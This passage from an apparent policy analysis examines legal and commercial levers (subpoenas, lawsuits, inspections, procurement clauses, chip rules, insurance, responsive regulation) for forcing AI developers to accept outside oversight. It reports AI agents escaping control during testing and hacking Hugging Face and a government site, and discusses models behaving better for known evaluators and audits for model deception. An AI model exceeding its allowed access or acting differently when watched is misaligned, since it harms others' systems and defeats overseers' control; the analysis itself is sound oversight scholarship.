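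Congress can also learn about a company from people outside it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators from METR and similar nonprofits have testified that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or try to restrain those models with written instructions.

State attorneys general have been more active. California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026, after opening a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that disobeys the court risks contempt. Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states that is seeking information about the same attack (Singh, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). Those states have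 also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, NPR). That demand matters because logs are often the only good evidence of what an agent did, and companies routinely delete old ones.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. In September 2025, both told OpenAI's board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review", as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports. They let the plan proceed the next month after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of the charity's board could halt a model's release. An attorney general has no comparable power over a developer that has always been an ordinary company.

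### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, the federal consumer protection and competition agency, can order a company to file a report under section 6(b) of the FTC Act even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. When the FTC does suspect wrongdoing, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

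The agency can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company need not have meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its safety controls every year, as the White House Accord envisages, but never hires one. A business that bought the developer's product partly because of the audits would have a good claim that it was misled. A claim based on Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators would be harder to win. OpenAI could reply that the promise was vague and that few people choose a chatbot because of the access METR has to its developer.

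The law on deception gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies against making promises, because a company can't break promises it hasn't made. SB 53 reduces that problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibiting them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, though a company can still write an undemanding framework.

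FTC settlements can require outside audits, but Facebook's case shows that these audits may miss a great deal. A 2012 settlement required the company to have an outsider assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the settlement.

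The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories over potential dangers to consumers. A senior official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, and Singh calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The inquiry doesn't mean the FTC has found any violation, and as Myrow notes, such investigations can last for years. It is consistent with Trump's view that existing agencies have enough power over AI companies. It will also test that view, because the FTC was set up to protect consumers, and most victims of the summer's attacks were not customers of the companies whose agents attacked them.

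### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the charity and the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida brought the first of those cases, with ten counts that included negligence and deceptive practices. California's case instead concerns what happens inside the company before a model reaches the public.

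In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it deliberately removed safeguards that it puts on released models. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

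Bonta makes two legal claims, and neither depends on a law about AI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state must prove only that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, not that a particular customer relied on them. The second is public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

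Public nuisance law lets courts address a hazard before it has injured everyone it might. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, and approved a fund to remove the paint from older houses. OpenAI can argue that its case is different because the paint was still on the walls, whereas the company says it has since strengthened its safeguards.

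The complaint's front page doesn't cite SB 53. Relying on older, general laws may make the case harder for the federal government to block, since the ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 exempted many laws that apply to AI and other products alike.

#### The remedies

California wants an injunction, a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair competition, give up the resulting profits and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

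The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If each misleading statement to the public counted separately, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation.

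Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The injunction is probably more important than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. The judge would have to write those requirements precisely enough to enforce, though methods of monitoring agents are changing quickly. The court might also appoint an expert to check compliance, which would amount to an outside audit that OpenAI could not refuse.

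#### Did OpenAI obstruct the investigation?

The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did not answer "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

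OpenAI denies this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. The state counters with a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics.

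Both accounts of the investigation could be true. OpenAI supplied the state's most striking number, but a company can give frequent briefings and still withhold the underlying records. The company decides what to mention in a briefing, so an investigator with complete logs can find things it left out or never noticed. A court could judge whether OpenAI had complied by comparing the subpoenas with its replies.

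#### What discovery could reveal

In discovery, the stage before a trial, each side has to give the other relevant evidence. Ho sees this as the lawsuit's other possible benefit, because it could produce a fuller account of what happened.

The state could ask for unredacted messages, records of all the incidents and the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke. It could find out who saw the early warnings and what they did about them. It could also question employees under oath, with OpenAI's lawyers present, and would not be limited to the employees OpenAI approved to speak to Apollo Research.

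But discovery is a poor substitute for an evaluation. It covers evidence relevant to the claims, which mostly concern past conduct, and it may come too late to affect the release of the next model. Lawyers' advice stays confidential, and a judge can keep trade secrets from the public. Myrow, who has covered many cases against technology companies, warned that the public might learn much less if the parties settled before trial. By early December no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

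### An inspector at the door

Subpoenas, lawsuits and SB 53 do not give officials the right to enter and inspect a laboratory. A state or Congress could create an inspectorate, but the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, would limit what its inspectors could do.

In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency had selected it on its own. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused to let him into the working area. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that Barlow was entitled to refuse.

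But the Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing a judge that the business was chosen under a reasonable, neutral plan, without evidence that it has broken the law. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the business, so the visit can still be a surprise.

An AI laboratory could therefore turn away an inspector who arrived without a warrant. The inspector could then get one by showing, for example, that the agency visits every developer above a certain size once a year. A plan to visit only companies that had criticised the president would not be neutral.

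#### Could the law dispense with the warrant?

*New York v. Burger* (1987) recognised an exception for closely regulated industries. Police officers had searched Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen vehicle parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search because New York law already required such businesses to have a licence, keep records and accept inspections. It set three conditions for warrantless inspections of an industry like this:

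- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law gives the owner protection comparable to a warrant, by making clear that inspections will occur and by limiting their time, place and scope.

A carefully written statute could probably satisfy the condition about protecting the owner, and the government's interest in preventing large cyberattacks or biological weapons would be hard to deny. It is more doubtful that inspections without a warrant are necessary. Stolen car parts can disappear within hours, whereas a frontier model takes months to train and leaves records on many machines. Logs are easier to delete than a model, but a judge can issue a surprise warrant for them too.

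Before a court considered those conditions, the government would have to show that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that training a model capable of attacking computer networks does pose such a risk. But hotels had been regulated far more heavily, and for far longer, than AI developers have been, so under current law a court would probably side with the developer.

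#### Demands for records

*Patel* also matters when an inspector only wants to see a laboratory's records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it.

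A statute that fined a developer on the spot for withholding its test logs would probably fail for the same reason. Letting the developer challenge the demand first would make the statute much more likely to be upheld. The Court noted that police officers who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register while they waited for a decision. An order to preserve digital logs could serve the same purpose.

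The government has two other ways to get in despite these protections. In an emergency, such as when an agent is attacking a hospital, officials might be able to enter without waiting for a judge. And if prosecutors have probable cause to believe a crime has occurred, they can obtain an ordinary search warrant and seize computers. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, though over a shooting rather than a cyberattack. The main federal hacking law applies to people who access a computer intentionally, so it fits poorly when a company's agents did something nobody at the company wanted.

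A compulsory private audit, such as Illinois requires, has features of both a government inspection and a voluntary audit. The Fourth Amendment normally restrains only the government, but in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railway companies carried out under federal rules. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable. A developer could use the case to argue that a compulsory audit is a government search, and the state would reply that an audit with a defined scope and advance notice is also reasonable.

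### Compelled speech and X Corp. v. Bonta

A law that makes a company publish information raises a separate problem under the First Amendment, because freedom of speech includes some freedom to stay silent. Courts usually accept laws that require a company to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but they are much more suspicious of laws that require it to express an opinion.

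*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contested categories. The state published the reports. Elon Musk's X argued that this forced it to take public positions on political controversies. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed that these reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional, because the reports would reveal the company's opinions on which speech was objectionable and not just facts about a product. California later agreed not to enforce the requirements.

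A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement on which experts disagree. The state has a reasonable answer, since SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and mostly requires it to describe its tests and procedures. A company that thinks the risk is negligible can publish that view, provided it isn't misleading. The state would have more trouble defending a law that required every developer to warn that its model might end civilisation.

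Requiring a company to report confidentially to a regulator should be easier to defend than requiring it to report publicly, because the company isn't forced to speak to the public. A duty to publish can also conflict with the Constitution's protection of property. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, because the law would have taken the manufacturers' trade secrets without compensation.

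### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI has tested these arguments against an AI law. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover matters such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information.

xAI sued Bonta in federal court in Los Angeles days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of data was a trade secret that the state would be taking without compensation, that the law compelled it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. The state replied in essence that a high-level summary would tell the public something useful without giving rivals a recipe.

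In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the required summary would reveal them, and it had not shown that its free speech claim was likely to succeed. The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI could still win by identifying a particular secret that the law would make it publish. Doing so in open court would be awkward, but a judge can examine such evidence in private.

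## Making refusal costly and cooperation worthwhile

Judge Bernal's ruling left xAI with a law it had to obey. Most outsiders cannot impose a legal obligation on a developer, but some control something it wants, such as a government contract or a supply of chips. This gives them leverage, meaning they can change the developer's choice by making refusal worse for it or cooperation better. People who favour using leverage would begin with mild pressure and increase it only if the developer kept refusing.

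### When a developer would accept oversight

A developer that cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, will accept oversight when

*A* < *pS* + *B*

*A* is the burden that access would place on the developer, including staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. Refusing brings a penalty of size *S* with probability *p*, so the expected penalty is *pS*. *B* is the value of any benefits that only cooperative developers receive.

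Suppose access would cost a developer $300 million, the penalty is $1.2 billion and the benefits are worth $100 million.

| Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Expected penalty plus benefits | Cost of access | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 million | $220 million | $300 million | Refuses |
| 20% | $240 million | $340 million | $300 million | Accepts |

The developer switches from refusing to cooperating once it believes the chance of a penalty is above one in six. A regulator that is secretly determined to act therefore has no influence until the developer believes it will.

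The rule also implies that moderate pressure works best on developers with little to hide, a weakness it shares with voluntary oversight. If a developer knows that testers would find a flaw and delay a release worth $2 billion, access would cost it $2.3 billion. Even if the penalty were certain, the penalty plus the benefits of cooperating would come to only $1.3 billion, so the developer would refuse.

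A developer may also look for a cheaper way to comply. If a five-day, $20 million test brings the same benefits and avoids the same penalty as a full audit, the developer will choose the test. Outsiders who use leverage therefore have to say how much access counts as cooperation.

### Making access cheaper

Outsiders can change the developer's choice without threats, by reducing *A*. To ease developers' fears about security, Hurel and colleagues propose matching safeguards to the type of access and dividing responsibility for them between the developer and the evaluator. An evaluator would get only the access its task needs, for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

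A secure testing facility, where evaluators use a model on machines that its weights cannot leave, could combine several of these protections. Suppose that the $300 million cost of access in the example consists of $150 million for the risk of leaks, $100 million for delay and $50 million for staff time. If the facility reduced the cost of leaks to $50 million, access would cost $200 million. The developer would then accept at a 10% chance of a penalty, because $220 million exceeds $200 million. It would accept whenever the chance of a penalty was above one in twelve, instead of one in six.

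One facility could serve several developers, so a government might find it cheaper than a series of legal disputes. But it would not make an embarrassing finding any less damaging.

### Who holds the levers

Some forms of leverage are already in use on AI developers, while others are only proposals.

| Lever | Who holds it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Government agencies | In use: US contracts let officials assess models and stop using them |
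| Chips | US Commerce Department | In use against companies from China and certain other countries, but not as a penalty for refusing safety tests |
| Cloud computing | Companies that rent out computing power | Mostly a proposal, though the chip rules make some data centres check their customers |
| Insurance | Insurers, and governments that can require cover | Proposal |
| Investment | Shareholders, lenders and securities regulators | General disclosure rules apply; making funding depend on an audit is only an idea |
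| Corporate custom | Businesses that buy models or build on them | Partly in use, through government contracts |
| Reputation | Journalists, evaluators and campaigners | In use |

#### Government purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, issued a standard contract clause for large language models on 28 September 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. If a material change weakens the model's safeguards, the contractor must disclose this within seven days.

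The clause took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that contractors have at most 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data, and must then send daily updates until they resolve it.

A developer can lose a contract like this quickly. An official can suspend a model without persuading a judge, which makes the threat more believable than most. But the clause covers only models that agencies buy, and a company may keep its most dangerous model in-house. It also gives the right to assess models to the customer, not to an independent auditor. Brundage and colleagues would go further and make outside audits part of public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that sold little to the government could still refuse without losing much.

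Suppliers have bargaining power too. The GSA's March draft banned AI components from non-American companies, but the agency dropped the ban in June after criticism from industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the GSA's June draft also dropped a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and protected trade secrets from the documentation requirements. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final version applies only if the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. Much of this narrowing was reasonable, since a supplier's back-office use of a chatbot has little to do with the safety of what it sells.

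Purchasing power can also serve aims other than safety, as the US defence department's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models shows. The GSA removed most of its language about "unbiased AI principles" but kept the right to assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". An administration could use that right to punish a company whose model gave answers it disliked. Developers who expect this have a legitimate reason to resist government testing, including genuine safety tests. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

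#### Chips and cloud computing

A developer needs a great many advanced chips to train a frontier model, and most of those chips depend on American technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires a licence to export these chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries on a restricted list. The effective date is 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

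The rules make private companies act as inspectors. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that an exporter must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying that the exporter would then be presumed to know of a violation. A data centre that refuses to answer may therefore get no chips. Supporters of AI oversight could use the same mechanism for developers that won't answer an evaluator's questions.

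So far the penalty depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it just by inviting auditors in and has no added reason to invite them. The department reviews licence applications case by case and could perhaps favour developers that accept outside testing, but the rules are meant to protect American national security. Their legal basis is also unsettled. WilmerHale points out that the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its authority.

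Cloud companies could apply pressure more selectively. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law give them a role like banks, which must check their customers' identities and block illicit payments. A cloud company would record which customers used enough computing power to train a frontier model, check some of what those customers reported to the government, and cut off those that broke the rules. It could probably use billing information and basic technical data it already has to tell training from ordinary use and measure the computing power involved. But it would need to see a developer's code and data to confirm that the developer had run a particular safety test.

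The proposal would be hardest to apply to the largest developers. Meta, the best-known company to refuse the EU's Code of Practice, runs its own data centres, so it has no cloud provider that could cut it off. Google is both a developer and a cloud company. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which have also invested in it and would lose money by cutting it off. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power, but an internal department is unlikely to shut down its employer's training run, so a government would have to check that the department did its job. They also warn that developers might move to countries with weaker rules unless several governments acted together.

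#### Insurance and investment

Insurers could refuse to cover developers that have no outside audit, or charge them more. In the earlier example, a premium discount of $100 million for audited developers would double the benefits of cooperation. The developer would then accept oversight even if the chance of a penalty were only 10%, because the expected penalty and the benefits would total $320 million.

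Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want frontier developers that sell to the government to have explicit cover for those risks. An insurer that covers AI accidents only because an old policy doesn't mention them has probably not priced the risk, and has little reason to ask about audits. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a market for such insurance.

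Insurance would put little pressure on developers unless they were required to buy it, because a rich developer could pay for ordinary losses itself. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of a disaster, and they may exclude the worst cases from cover.

Nearly every frontier developer needs a great deal of capital, and investors could refuse to provide it without an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less demanding step, which is for investors to help fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are. But investors may prefer a fast release to a careful one, since other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident. Ordinary shareholders sometimes have little say. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

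Companies whose shares trade publicly must also tell investors about material risks. A company that concealed a serious safety failure could face a lawsuit from shareholders who lost money when the failure became known. But these rules protect investors rather than the public, and a company could obey them by disclosing that it allows no outside testing. A securities regulator would have much more leverage if it could make an audit a condition of listing. There is a precedent in a US law under which foreign companies could be delisted if American officials could not inspect their auditors.

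#### Corporate customers and reputation

A large business that builds a product on someone else's model can ask for test results before it signs a contract. The GSA's clause gives some businesses a reason to ask. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a government contractor may be responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even when another company controls the model. The contractor may depend on that company to report changes, security incidents and modifications for foreign governments, so Legal 500 advises contractors to write these duties into their supply agreements. Such agreements extend the government's leverage to developers that have no direct contract with it.

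It doesn't extend to all of them, because the final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, saying obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship." If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer may never touch the data and may owe the contractor nothing. Customers without a government contract have less reason to insist, and a small customer can't expect a frontier developer to rewrite its terms. Even a large customer has little bargaining power if switching to a rival would mean rebuilding its software and the rival is no more open.

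Reputational pressure is the only kind outsiders can apply without a contract or law. It seems to have helped in October 2026, when Anthropic moved towards the publication rights that Amodei had promised in public. It has had less effect on Meta's position on the Code. Criticism works best against a company that markets itself as careful, and least well when the company sees its refusal as a matter of principle.

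### Responsive regulation

Outsiders who have several ways to put pressure on a developer must decide which to use first. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, legal scholar Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. Warnings and fines come next, and at the narrow top are penalties that can close a business, such as the loss of its licence.

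Braithwaite says in *Responsive regulation* that a regulator should normally try milder measures until they fail, while making clear that it can impose harsher ones. Companies are more willing to solve a problem by discussion if they believe the alternative is worse. Gunningham (2023) describes the regulator as escalating only when dialogue fails and easing off when the company responds well.

The case for starting gently is based partly on cost, since a conversation is cheaper than a court case, and partly on how managers behave. Gunningham contrasts responsive regulation with pure deterrence, which is based on the assumption that companies take costly measures only when they expect to be caught and harshly punished. The inequality *A* < *pS* + *B* is based on much the same assumption. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that managers have mixed motives. Some obey a rule because it is the law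 or because they think it is right, and they may become resentful and legalistic if officials treat them as cheats. Others will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that starts with persuasion but can punish has a suitable response to both, even if it can't tell in advance which kind it is facing.

Lifting penalties when a developer cooperates matters as much as escalating them when it refuses. Once a developer has paid a fine, it cannot recover the money by cooperating, so that fine no longer gives it a reason to change its mind. A suspended contract does, provided that the government restores the contract when the developer lets the evaluators in.

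Braithwaite has since added a pyramid of supports, with rewards that increase as a company improves. For an AI developer, these might include an earlier place in a testing queue or public recognition. He also stresses that a third party, such as a campaign group, should take part, because businesses are likely to capture a regulator that deals only with them. Where the state is too weak to escalate against a powerful company, he suggests "networked escalation", in which the state brings in other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot make anyone submit a model, could try something similar by asking public purchasers to prefer models it has tested.

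As evidence that the approach works, Braithwaite cites a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, a study of companies' disclosures, and more than 100 working papers from a tax research centre. He is a founder of the theory, and many of the working papers rely on qualitative evaluations. A tax office also deals with the same companies every year under fairly settled rules, unlike anyone who oversees frontier AI.

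### How escalation might work

Larkfield, a hypothetical American developer, sells its models in Europe. Its newest model is good at hacking. Larkfield says the model is safe but lets no outsider test it, citing trade secrets. Europe has the legal powers for most of the steps below, though the commercial step would need purchasing terms like the GSA's.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Evidence they need |
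|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | EU AI Office | Offers tests in a secure facility and asks what Larkfield objects to | Larkfield's public claims and the lack of any outside test |
| Formal request | European Commission | Demands safety records by a deadline | A legal basis and a stated purpose, but no proof of wrongdoing |
| Commercial pressure | Public purchasers and large customers | Delay new contracts | Larkfield's failure to produce an outside assessment when they ask for one |
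| Compulsory evaluation | European Commission, with independent experts | Demands access to the model | Signs that the records are insufficient, or grounds for investigating a systemic risk |
| Fine | European Commission | Penalises the refusal | Proof that Larkfield withheld access intentionally or negligently |
| Restriction or withdrawal | European Commission | Limits the model's sale or removes it from the market | Grounds for thinking that the measure is necessary and appropriate |

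During the talks, Larkfield puts its chance of a penalty at 10% and refuses. Because of the formal request, it now thinks the chance is nearer 20%. If its costs are the same as in the first example, it accepts, and the matter ends there. The Commission should then treat Larkfield as cooperative and offer it a prompt test of its next model, because a company that gets no credit for giving way has less reason to do so again.

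Suppose instead that Larkfield knows of a serious flaw. It answers the request with marketing documents. Two large customers ask for an independent assessment, and Larkfield offers them its own test results. The Commission then demands access, and Larkfield provides a connection so slow that the experts cannot finish their tests. The Commission can now fine Larkfield for obstruction without showing that the model is dangerous. This matters because the obstruction has kept anyone else from finding out whether it is.

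Withdrawal requires a stronger case. The Commission would want evidence about the model itself, perhaps from customers who had seen it attack a system. It could also use risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs more safeguards or should not go on sale. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help to set these thresholds instead of leaving them to developers. If the Commission had announced in advance that a certain level of hacking ability would trigger an investigation, Larkfield would find it harder to call the decision arbitrary.

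### Where escalation can fail

#### Secrecy

Larkfield's refusal was easy to see because everyone knew the model existed. No one can penalise a developer for withholding a model that outsiders have never heard of. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, note that researchers have extensively studied how inspectors negotiate with a company after they arrive on site. When a developer refuses oversight, the main difficulty is getting inspectors on site at all. A regulator can punish a known refusal by escalating, but it needs some other way to discover hidden models and incidents.

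#### Slow procedures

Delay favours the developer. Suppose a case lasts four years, Larkfield releases one model a year, and it faces a 20% chance of a single $1.2 billion penalty at the end. If it refuses access throughout, it saves $1.2 billion in access costs, gives up $400 million in benefits and expects to lose $240 million to the penalty, which leaves it $560 million better off. A separate penalty for each release would remove most of this advantage, as would a quick penalty that lasted until the company cooperated, such as a suspended contract.

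#### Penalties too severe to be believed

Officials may hesitate to ban a model that thousands of businesses rely on, which weakens the threat of a ban. If a ban would cost Larkfield $20 billion but the company sees only a 0.5% chance of one, the expected penalty is $100 million. Adding the $100 million in benefits from cooperating brings the total to $200 million, less than the $300 million it would cost Larkfield to provide access. A smaller penalty of $1.2 billion would raise the total to $340 million if Larkfield thought it had a 20% chance of paying it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued for a range of penalties because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic may never be able to use it.

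A penalty gives developers a reason to cooperate only if they know how cooperating would help them avoid it. The United States has not made this clear. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A developer that took him at his word would expect no penalty for refusing oversight. Yet the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed developers that severe action was possible, without showing them how to win approval.

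#### Harm that comes first

Starting with persuasion makes sense when the regulator can be wrong for a while without serious harm. OpenAI itself learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days afterwards, so persuasion begun that week would have come too late.

A regulator can start on a higher step when the danger is grave, and Braithwaite describes the preference for lower steps as a presumption, not a fixed rule. The Commission could order interim measures, but it would still need some evidence of an urgent risk. Newman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, so that the warning comes before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google, which has used such a margin, reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that it had accelerated work on safeguards in case a later version reached the critical level. A regulator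 could use a similar warning to demand outside tests before release, while there was still time to respond to a refusal. But it would have to get the warning from the developer or find a way to test the model without the developer's help.

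## Scrutiny without the developer's permission

Anyone can test a released model without asking its developer. Supporters of such testing argue that a company that sells a product to the public must accept that the public will examine it. They also think findings are most trustworthy when the company has given the testers nothing it could later withdraw.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads. Both models had passed official laboratory tests, yet one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised a laboratory test and cut emissions during it. An AI developer could similarly give known evaluators a better-behaved version of its model, but would struggle to do so with testers it cannot tell apart from other customers. Volkswagen admitted the deception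 in September 2015, but only after regulators used the threat of withholding approval of its new cars to add to the pressure from the road tests.

Some people who test without permission are more independent than others. Adan and colleagues treat evaluators as controlling their own resources only if a provider cannot withdraw those resources at its discretion. A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights meets that standard, but one who tests ChatGPT through a paid account does not, because OpenAI can close the account.

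### Testing what the public can use

Outsiders usually test a model by sending prompts through an ordinary account or API and scoring the answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outside researchers have found in released models. Some safeguards failed when people asked in languages that are rare in training data. Others disappeared when customers fine-tuned a model through the developer's own service.

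A test can establish more when the tester can ask the model more questions. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model which screens job applications favours men. If it accepts 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the 10-point gap may be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With the same rates among 2,500 men and 2,500 women, the margin falls to about 3 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

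Asking a model more questions cannot always make up for having less access to it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access in measuring gaps between groups. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Access to a single internal layer made most of the difference in catching lies by four large language models. The first two experiments used simple classifiers built for the study, so their results may not hold for frontier models. But they suggest that an outsider with a large budget and no permission can audit well for discrimination, but is at a real disadvantage when looking for deception.

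Testers can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A product that handled 100 million conversations a day could still fail about 100,000 times a day.

Open weights remove some of these limits. A researcher who runs the model on private machines has white-box access without an agreement. So although DeepSeek and Alibaba have stayed out of the EU's Code, they are among the easiest frontier developers to examine this way. A licence may still carry conditions, and Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended if someone used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

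### User reports and broken promises

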